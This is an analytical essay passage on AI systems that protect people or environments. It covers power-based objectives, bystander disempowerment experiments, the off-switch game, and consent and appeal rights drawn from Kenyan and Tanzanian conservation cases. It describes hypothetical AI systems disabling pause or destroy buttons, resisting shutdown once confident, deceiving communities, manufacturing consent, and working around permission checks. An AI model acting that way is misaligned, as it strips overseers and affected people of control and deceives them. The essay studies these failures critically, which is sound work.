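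Their proof uses a different formula for power than their definitions do, so its numerical thresholds are unreliable. But a simple example that follows the definitions shows the same pattern. Suppose a person has eight options with the system's help and two without it, and each working button doubles the number of options. If ξ, η and ρ are all 1, the shortfall at each step is 1 divided by the number of options.

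| Situation | Options | Shortfall per step |
|---|---|---|
| System helping, no working button | 8 | 0.125 |
| System helping, one working button | 16 | 0.0625 |
| System paused, and the person can restart it | 4 | 0.25 |
| System destroyed | 2 | 0.5, permanently |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the system keeps a pause button if it expects to spend less than about a third of the time paused. It disables a destroy button if it estimates that the chance of someone pressing the button is more than about 1 in 600 at each step.

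A more helpful system tolerates less interruption, so people would find it hardest to stop the systems they relied on most. For example, a system that raised the person's options from 2 to 2,048 would disable even the pause button if it expected to be paused more than about 0.1% of the time.

This partly repeats the failure of other protective objectives, because the system takes a choice away from people to protect something, in this case their own power. Unlike a planner that scores only forest, this system counts the loss of the button, but it calculates that losing its help would be worse.

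There is a reasonable case for disabling the destroy button. If the system provides irreplaceable medical care, someone who presses the button by accident could take away far more options than the button gives people. Disabling it is then a safety measure, like a fence at the top of the stairs, and a pause button can deal with many emergencies.

However, the model assumes that the person is equally likely to press the button whether or not the system works properly. In practice, people would mostly want to destroy a system because they believed it was doing harm, so an attempt to press the button is evidence that the system has overestimated how much it helps. A faulty system that was certain it was helping would disable the button for the same reason as a good one.

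Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might refuse to be destroyed, or even paused. They reply that it would refuse only when this increased human power as the system measures it, so it isn't clear that refusing is undesirable. This is weak reassurance, because the people trying to shut the system down may dispute that measurement. A rule that people can always shut it down, whatever it calculates, would be safer. Heitzig and Potham do call for thorough, independent attempts to find faults in their approach.

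Heitzig and Potham also suggest making the system assume that at any step it might break down, or become corrupted and start working against people's power. Planning for a breakdown would discourage the system from making people depend on it, which matters because people who lose AI help can do worse than those who never had it. Planning for corruption might also give the system a reason to leave the destroy button working, though Heitzig and Potham don't analyse that case.

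### When helping one person disempowers another

Heitzig and Potham's objective covers everyone the system knows about, but most assistants serve one user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study what happens to a bystander, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant wasn't built to serve. They define the disempowerment of a bystander as

D = J(reference) − J(assistant)

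where J is the bystander's empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps discounted. They use a version of empowerment that measures how much the bystander's actions do affect later states, rather than the most they could. The reference is an assistant that acts at random in the same environment. If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

To test this, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small worlds containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goal square, which moves elsewhere when they reach it. Boxes block their way, and only the assistant can move them. The researchers generated 100 five-by-five layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to work out the user's goal and help the user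 reach it, and neither objective included the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment: maximising user empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment: inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

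The rates range from 27% to 96%. The objective makes a large difference in the last two rows, even though the layouts are the same, but the difference isn't statistically significant in the first two. Under the empowerment objective, the most capable assistant disempowered bystanders least often, so greater ability doesn't always increase the risk to bystanders. A designer therefore can't judge that risk from the layout or the assistant's abilities alone.

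To explain the gap in the last row, Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant may have treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with its plans for the user, and frozen the bystander to remove that noise. Similarly, in the forest example, removing the villagers made the forest's area more predictable. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment on the simplifying assumption that the bystander moved at random, so it had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them. This assumption protected the bystander even though the assistant had no concern for them.

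The assistants disempowered bystanders in several other ways. One that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not help the user.

In that last case, leaving the box in place counts as disempowerment because the baseline is a random assistant, which might free the bystander by luck. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing. The percentages would therefore change with a different baseline, and they come from tiny worlds that the researchers generated with the user boxed in at the start. They show that an assistant can easily disempower bystanders without any hostile aim, but not how often this happens in real settings such as an office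 or a forest.

In a separate set of 110 layouts, maximising the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. A plain sum also lets a large gain for the user offset the bystander's loss. Heitzig and Potham's formula would limit this offsetting, but it hasn't yet been tested in Disempower-Grid.

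### The model of human behaviour

To estimate what people could achieve, Heitzig and Potham's system needs an accurate model of how they would act in pursuit of each goal. Small errors in that model can matter a lot. In their menu example, the best number of options is about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the right option. With ζ at 2, a β of 3 gives a menu of about 19 options, while a β of 1 gives about two. A system that underestimated people would take most of their choices away and record this as an increase in their power.

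The same mistake could hide the harm of an eviction. If the model doesn't include a herder's knowledge of where to find water in a drought, it underestimates both the herder's ability to live on that land and the loss from moving away. Heitzig and Potham also worry that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, leading to "wishful thinking" about how much the system helps.

The list of possible goals can cause similar errors. Suppose a system lists 40 things a family could do in a town and only five it could do in a forest. If the family could do each of them with certainty, moving from the forest to the town would raise its power from 2.3 bits to 5.3, however much the family valued the forest. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system could also exploit the choice of goals to raise its own score. Counting every possible state of the world as a goal would avoid a biased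 list, but each pattern of switches on the useless panel would then count as a goal too.

### Who counts as a person

The formula treats people equally only if someone has put them on its list. If a village is missing from the data, its residents add nothing to the shortfall, so the system can take away all their options without lowering its score. Evicted people without legal title or a registered address are among the most likely to be left out.

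The score also depends on how the list of people changes, because every extra person with limited power adds to the shortfall. At a ξ of 2, four people with 1 bit each have a P of 0, but three such people have a P of 0.42. If the list included only people alive at the time, the score would improve when someone died. Keeping the dead on the list with no power would make a death lower the score, but the system would still have a reason to prevent births. Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem in their model by fixing the set of people in advance. They accept that large-scale use of the approach would probably raise questions about population ethics and who counts as human.

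### Manipulating what people expect

The objective can also reward deception. People's ability to reach their goals depends on what they expect others to do, and false expectations sometimes produce better results. Suppose two villages share a well, and each will take too much if it expects the other to. A system could falsely tell each village that the other had agreed to ration its water. Both would take less, the well would last longer, and the system would record an increase in human power.

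Heitzig and Potham recognize this possibility and suggest adding a penalty for differences between what people believe about one another and what the system predicts, which would discourage such lies. But a large enough gain could still outweigh the penalty. If the system had helped the villages talk to each other, they might also have reached a real agreement, knowing what they were agreeing to.

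### Measuring power without maximising it

Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues don't claim that any measure in their paper, including empowerment and the ability to reach goals, is a safe objective by itself. They propose using a deployed system's records to compare how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve it by chance. A narrowing gap between the two rates could be an early sign that users are losing control.

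The comparison needs accurate records of what people were trying to do, and it covers only the goals someone thought to list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against training a system to improve this score, because the system might learn to influence the measurement.

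## Consent, rights and the power to stop as limits on a protective goal

A system that measures people's power can get the measurement wrong and then disable the button that would stop it. Another approach is to let people outside the system refuse, appeal against or halt its actions, whatever its score. Governments and conservation organisations adopted such safeguards after decades of evictions, so there is a record of how they work and fail.

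### What the texts require

Free, prior and informed consent is a community's right to agree to or refuse a project before it starts, knowing what it involves. The United Nations (2007) set out its best-known form in the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which isn't a treaty and doesn't by itself bind governments. Article 10, the strictest part, bans forcible removal and allows relocation only with consent, after agreement on fair compensation and, where possible, with the option of return.

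Articles 19 and 32 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples require governments to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent to laws and projects that affect them. A government can therefore argue that it may go ahead if it consulted in good faith but did not get consent. Other articles recognise rights to traditional land, to redress for land taken without consent and to a prompt decision in disputes. Article 46 allows limits on all these rights, but only if the limits are lawful, non-discriminatory and strictly necessary to protect other people's rights or meet a democratic society's most compelling needs.

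Target 3 of the 2022 Global Biodiversity Framework commits governments to conserving at least 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. It also requires equitable governance and respect for the rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities, including over their traditional territories. The target doesn't mention consent, but the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Consolidated guidance notes for the targets of the Kunming-Montreal Biodiversity Framework* (2024) adds that decisions about these territories must include obtaining consent. Another part of the framework, *Section C. Considerations for the implementation of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework*, calls for respecting these rights in accordance with both national legislation and international law, which is a problem where national law itself excludes people.

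Target 3 sets a numerical goal for area but not for rights. Under Target 1, on spatial planning, an optional indicator counts the countries that are implementing laws or policies on consent in conservation. A country could be included in that count even if it had not sought the consent of a particular village.

### The Ogiek judgments

The Ogiek, who number about 52,000, traditionally lived by hunting, gathering and keeping bees in Kenya's Mau Forest. Claridge (2026), their former lead counsel, recounts their case in *From declaratory justice to enforceable authority*. In October 2009 the government gave the Ogiek and other settlers 14 days to leave. The African Commission asked Kenya to suspend the notice, and that eviction didn't go ahead. In 2012 the Commission took the case to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, whose judgments are binding, unlike the Commission's ruling on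 the Batwa.

In 2017 the court found that Kenya had violated the Ogiek's rights to property, religion and culture, among others. Kenya had argued that protecting the forest justified removing them. According to The Standard's *Nine years after historic court win, Ogiek are still fighting*, the court found no evidence that the Ogiek had destroyed the forest. The government itself had allowed commercial logging and tea plantations there.

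Kenya then argued that it only had to give the Ogiek access to the forest. The court disagreed in 2022 and ordered Kenya to return their ancestral land under collective title, along with other remedies. In December 2025 the court ruled on whether Kenya had complied, its first such ruling on any government. The table draws on Claridge and on the court's own summary, *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v. Republic of Kenya* (2025).

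| Order in 2022 | Deadline | Finding in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 157.85 million shillings in compensation | One year | No payment |
| Map the ancestral land and grant collective title | Two years | Task forces, but no title or realistic timetable |
| Open talks about leases and concessions on the land | None stated | Not begun |
| Fully recognise the Ogiek as an Indigenous people | None stated | Incomplete; a separate entry in the census was not enough |
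| Consult the Ogiek effectively | None stated | Some consultation, below the required standard |
| Set up a community development fund | One year | No tangible progress |
| Publish the judgments | Six months | Not done |
| Report on progress | One year | Nearly two years late |

Kenya said that land titling was complex and that full compliance would take money and time. That may be true of titling, but publishing a judgment costs little, and the court rejected the explanation that a change of government had prevented publication. The ten Ogiek communities had already agreed on boundaries and drawn up registers of their members.

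Evictions also continued. ESCR-Net reports that the authorities evicted about 600 Ogiek in 2020 and 700 in 2023. In May 2024, a Kenyan court dismissed a case in which the Ogiek sought protection, because the Mau was legally a public forest. The African Court holds that a government can't use its domestic law to excuse a breach of its international obligations, but forest guards work under the domestic law.

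Claridge writes that Kenya had until 4 June 2026 to submit a detailed plan. The Standard reported the next day that implementation had stalled. Sayagie reports in *Treasury opens public participation on Sh157.85m Ogiek compensation fund* that Kenya's Treasury has opened consultation on draft rules for managing the compensation. In September 2026, the Ogiek Peoples' Development Program, Land is Life and MADRE wrote in their *Joint Submission to the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women* (2026) that Kenya had still not fully carried out the judgments.

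Kenya has paid Mau evictees 2.6 billion shillings, which is separate from this award and more than 16 times as large. allAfrica reports that in an earlier phase the government gave 2,000 families 300,000 shillings each to leave the forest and buy land elsewhere. The government has therefore paid people to leave before giving the Ogiek legal title to stay.

### Permission before a restriction

Consent is of little use if officials ask for it after the decision, because a community first heard once construction has started can no longer decide whether the project should exist. In February 2026 the Keiyo community in Kenya complained that a $2.68 million conservation project was going up across their ancestral land, including burial sites, without their consent. allAfrica's *The $2.68 Million Fence Vs. the Forest's People* (2026) reports that the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) registered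 the complaint in March and began reviewing whether it was eligible. The claim is still an allegation.

The same thing happened to the Ogiek in Kenya. The African Court considered evidence that the government had set up task forces, lifted restrictions on land sales and fenced the forest without properly consulting them. Kenya produced attendance lists to show that it had involved them extensively, but the lists don't show whether the Ogiek's answers could have changed anything.

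The AI counterpart is a rule that an agent must get permission before it restricts anyone. Such a rule would need:

- A broad definition of restriction, which covers slowing someone's access or making it more expensive as well as cutting it off.
- A way of finding the people affected, including those missing from the official records.
- A default of leaving things as they are when nobody answers.
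- A ban on preparatory steps that would make refusal costly, such as ordering the fence first.

An agent also needs permission from the people it would restrict, not just from its user. Agents don't always ask even their users for permission.

### Options that the guardian may not remove

People can also agree to leave because staying has become unbearable. In 2022 Tanzania began relocating people from Ngorongoro to Msomera, a village about 600 km away, aiming to move more than 82,000 in total. It describes the relocations as voluntary, but Human Rights Watch (2024) found that since 2021 the authorities had cut back schools and health centres, limited access to grazing and cultural sites, and enforced a ban on growing crops. Human Rights Watch reported separately that they had also downgraded the area's Endulen Hospital. Down To Earth's *Maasai displacement fears grow as Tanzania moves to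 reshape Ngorongoro* describes Msomera as drier, with less reliable pasture.

Suppose a family values its present life at 100 and the new village at 60, so it would refuse to move. If officials close the clinic and the school, staying might be worth only 50, and the family signs a form agreeing to move. The form records a voluntary choice, and moving leaves the family 10 better off than staying would, but 40 worse off than before the programme began. The fair baseline is the family's life before officials started changing it.

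For an AI system, the equivalent protection is a list of options that it must not take away from people, such as reaching a well or logging in to an account. These would be hard constraints. A large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh a penalty for removing an option, but it can't override a hard constraint, as the example of the two map cells showed. The system would have to measure whether people can actually use each option, because a rule that only required a hospital to exist would have allowed the downgrading at Endulen.

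Such a list protects only the people and options on it. India's Forest Rights Act lets forest-dwelling communities, known as Adivasis, apply for title to their customary land. Domínguez and Luoma report that the procedure largely failed in practice, and that conservation groups then sought a court order to evict more than two million people on the grounds that their applications had failed. An AI system that treated every unregistered person as unprotected would repeat this, so it should by default protect people whose status is unclear.

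The wording of the constraint also matters. "Do not take away anyone's access to the well" limits what the system does, but "Make sure nobody loses access to the well" is another protective objective, and it could lead the system to keep strangers away in case they damage the well.

### Appeal to someone other than the system

A community that thinks a UNDP project has broken the rules can complain to UNDP's Social and Environmental Compliance Unit, but the unit belongs to UNDP's own audit office. In the case covered by UNDP's *Investigation Report for Case #SECU0010* (2025), about a project in Myanmar, the audit director sent the unit's findings to the head of UNDP, who would decide what to do about them. The investigators may well be honest and thorough, but UNDP still makes the final decision on complaints about its own projects.

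Complaints can also take too long to investigate. In August 2018, six Indigenous communities near a proposed protected area at Messok Dja, in the Republic of Congo, complained about a project that had begun in October 2017. UNDP's *Final Investigation Report* (2020) is dated June 2020, 22 months after the complaint and about halfway through the project's planned life. In a similar case in Cameroon, complainants told UNDP that wildlife guards had beaten them for more than ten years, and wrote, "We have not accepted these projects that are ruining our lives." Investigators drafted their report about 19 months after setting the terms of the inquiry.

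An appeal body needs both independence and the power to change the decision. The African Court is independent of Kenya's government but has no police or budget to make Kenya pay. UNDP's head could stop a UNDP project the same day but is not independent of UNDP.

Continued monitoring seems to help a little. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights keeps supervising governments after a judgment, and Claridge cites research showing that this oversight raised compliance by about 3% a year. The effect depended on civil society groups taking part.

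People affected by an AI system would need to be able to appeal to a person or body that neither the system nor its operator controls. Whoever hears the appeal would need the system's records, the reasons for the decision and the authority to reverse it. A second copy of the same model would be poorly suited to decide appeals, since it would probably make the same mistakes. The restriction should also normally be suspended during the appeal, because software can shut someone out in a second, while an appeal that takes 22 months may succeed too late to help.

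### Assistance games and the off switch

All these safeguards fail if the system resists correction. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes building AI so that it has a reason to accept correction. In an assistance game, a person and a robot share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences. Only the person knows those preferences, so the robot has to learn them from what the person does. An order to stop therefore gives the robot useful information about what the person wants.

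The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues published in 2017, is a simple case. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person switch it off. If U is the action's value to the person, acting is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible. Switching off is worth 0. A person who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth

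E[max(U, 0)]

This is never lower than either of the other values.

Suppose a guardian is considering closing a forest path because of falling rocks. It estimates a 70% chance that residents would be glad of the closure, which would then be worth 10 to them, and a 30% chance that the path is their only way to water, in which case closing it would be worth −20 to them.

| Guardian's choice | If residents want it closed (70%) | If they need the path (30%) | Expected value |
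|---|---|---|---|
| Close the path at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the closure and let residents stop it | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The guardian does best by letting residents decide, because they know whether they need the path. Disabling their switch would lower the expected value from 7 to 1, so the guardian has no reason to do it.

Russell adds that a robot in an assistance game will tend to avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so the robot can treat the state of the world as evidence of what they want. A well-worn path, for example, suggests that somebody uses it. This is a better reason for caution than the starting-state baseline gives, because people can override the evidence by saying they want a change.

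### When the reason to defer disappears

The guardian defers to residents because it is uncertain and expects them to know better. Assuming residents make the wrong choice equally often in both cases, the table shows how often they can be wrong before the guardian does better by ignoring them.

| Guardian's confidence that residents want the closure | Value of closing at once | Value of deferring if residents never err | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
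|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

At 95% confidence, the guardian overrules people who are wrong more than about one time in ten. A delay that causes a loss of more than 1 would have the same effect. At 100% confidence, the guardian gains nothing by asking. Its incentive to defer therefore shrinks as it learns, and a long record of correct guesses could make it less likely to let people stop it.

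That would be reasonable if its confidence were always justified, but a guardian that had never considered that the path might lead to water could be completely certain and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives examples in which a programmer's error in describing the possible preferences removes the system's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The theory's guarantee fails when the system has a mistake like this, which is also when people most need the off switch.

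A guardian that judges outcomes only by their effect on the forest has no incentive to let residents decide. If closing the path is worth 10 to the forest whatever residents think, closing it at once scores 10, while letting them decide scores 7 because they might refuse. The guardian would learn nothing about the trees from their refusal. Uncertainty leads an agent to defer to people only if it is uncertain about what they want and its goal is to provide it.

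The outcome also depends on who can stop the system. If a park manager who never uses the path approves every closure, the expected value to residents falls back to 1. Russell lists how a machine should weigh several people's interests as an open problem.

### What company rules require

Companies don't rely on a mathematical incentive of this kind. They write rules for their models and train the models to follow them.

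Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally puts safety first when aims conflict, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Claude may object or refuse to take part, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction or shutdown. The priority on safety is meant to hold even when Claude is confident in its own judgement.

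The constitution's hard constraints limit Claude's own actions and are not goals for it to promote. For example, Claude must never help create a biological weapon, but it is not instructed to do whatever it takes to stop others from creating one. For now, the constitution also largely rules out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, which an earlier Claude model did in the simulated drug company.

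Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. An AI guarding a forest would have to leave it less protected if protecting it further meant breaking those rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

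The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec states that a model should not adopt goals beyond its instructions, such as preserving itself, avoiding shutdown or enforcing laws and morality. It should not even act solely to benefit humanity unless told to. When it works independently, it should stay within an agreed scope that covers acceptable side effects and when to stop.

OpenAI's approach guards most directly against a model inventing a protective mission, but it helps less when an operator assigns one. Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's judgement within its limits, so it may handle unforeseen cases better but is harder to check. Microsoft's rule about failing the task is the easiest to test. Written rules don't guarantee behaviour, and Anthropic has found through its own monitoring that models have worked around permission checks.

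These rules mainly protect the ability of developers, operators and users to control models. They also include instructions to avoid harming other people, but a woman whose path an agent has closed can't give the agent an order or switch it off. Company rules are closer to a park service's internal discipline than to Article 10. The woman would need a right that her government or the operator had agreed to honour, and somewhere to enforce it.

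### Could a veto block urgent protection?

An obvious objection to requiring consent is that some threats can't wait. A fire can cross a valley in an afternoon, while a community may need months to discuss a proposal. A community's veto can also be unfair to outsiders, such as the people downstream who depend on the Mau's rivers. Kenya told the African Court that it had treaty duties to protect the environment for all of Africa, not only for the Ogiek.

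Much of this conflict goes away if people's consent is required only for restrictions on them. Rangers don't need a village's permission to put out a fire or arrest a commercial poacher. Emergency closures can also be legitimate if they are short and easy to reverse. For instance, an AI guardian could have authority to close a path for 72 hours if it notified somebody independent and the path reopened automatically afterwards. The guardian must not be able to renew the closure itself, because a series of 72-hour closures could last for years.

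Under these limits, a community might still refuse a permanent closure that a rare species needs, and the species might die out. Article 46 would let a government override the refusal in a sufficiently compelling case, but the government should then have to prove that the closure is necessary and that no milder measure would work. Lack of time rarely prevented consultation in the cases described here. Kenya, for example, had years to consult the Ogiek.

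### Could a persuasive system manufacture consent?

Requiring consent gives a guardian with a fixed goal a reason to become good at getting consent. Suppose the guardian scores 10 points for closing the path but needs a resident to agree first. It can improve its chances by leaving out the drawbacks, choosing whom to ask or asking again. If a tired resident has a 10% chance of agreeing to each request, the chance of at least one yes in ten requests is about 65%.

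Russell describes a similar effect in social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks. These algorithms can learn to change users to make their clicks easier to predict, instead of just finding what users like.

An assistance-game agent has less reason to do this. In the path example, talking residents into always saying yes would lower the expected value from 7 to 1, because their answers would no longer carry information. But this protection depends on the agent judging the result by what residents wanted beforehand. If persuasion can change what they want, and the agent scores the result by their new wishes, persuading them has an expected value of 10, compared with 7 for asking. Russell treats changeable preferences as another unsolved problem.

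The system that proposes the closure should not also explain it to residents or record their answers. Residents should have an adviser whom the operator can't dismiss, a limit on repeated requests and the right to withdraw their consent later. An auditor could also check how often people refuse. If thousands of people have agreed and nobody has refused, refusing was probably difficult, although the proposals may have been excellent.
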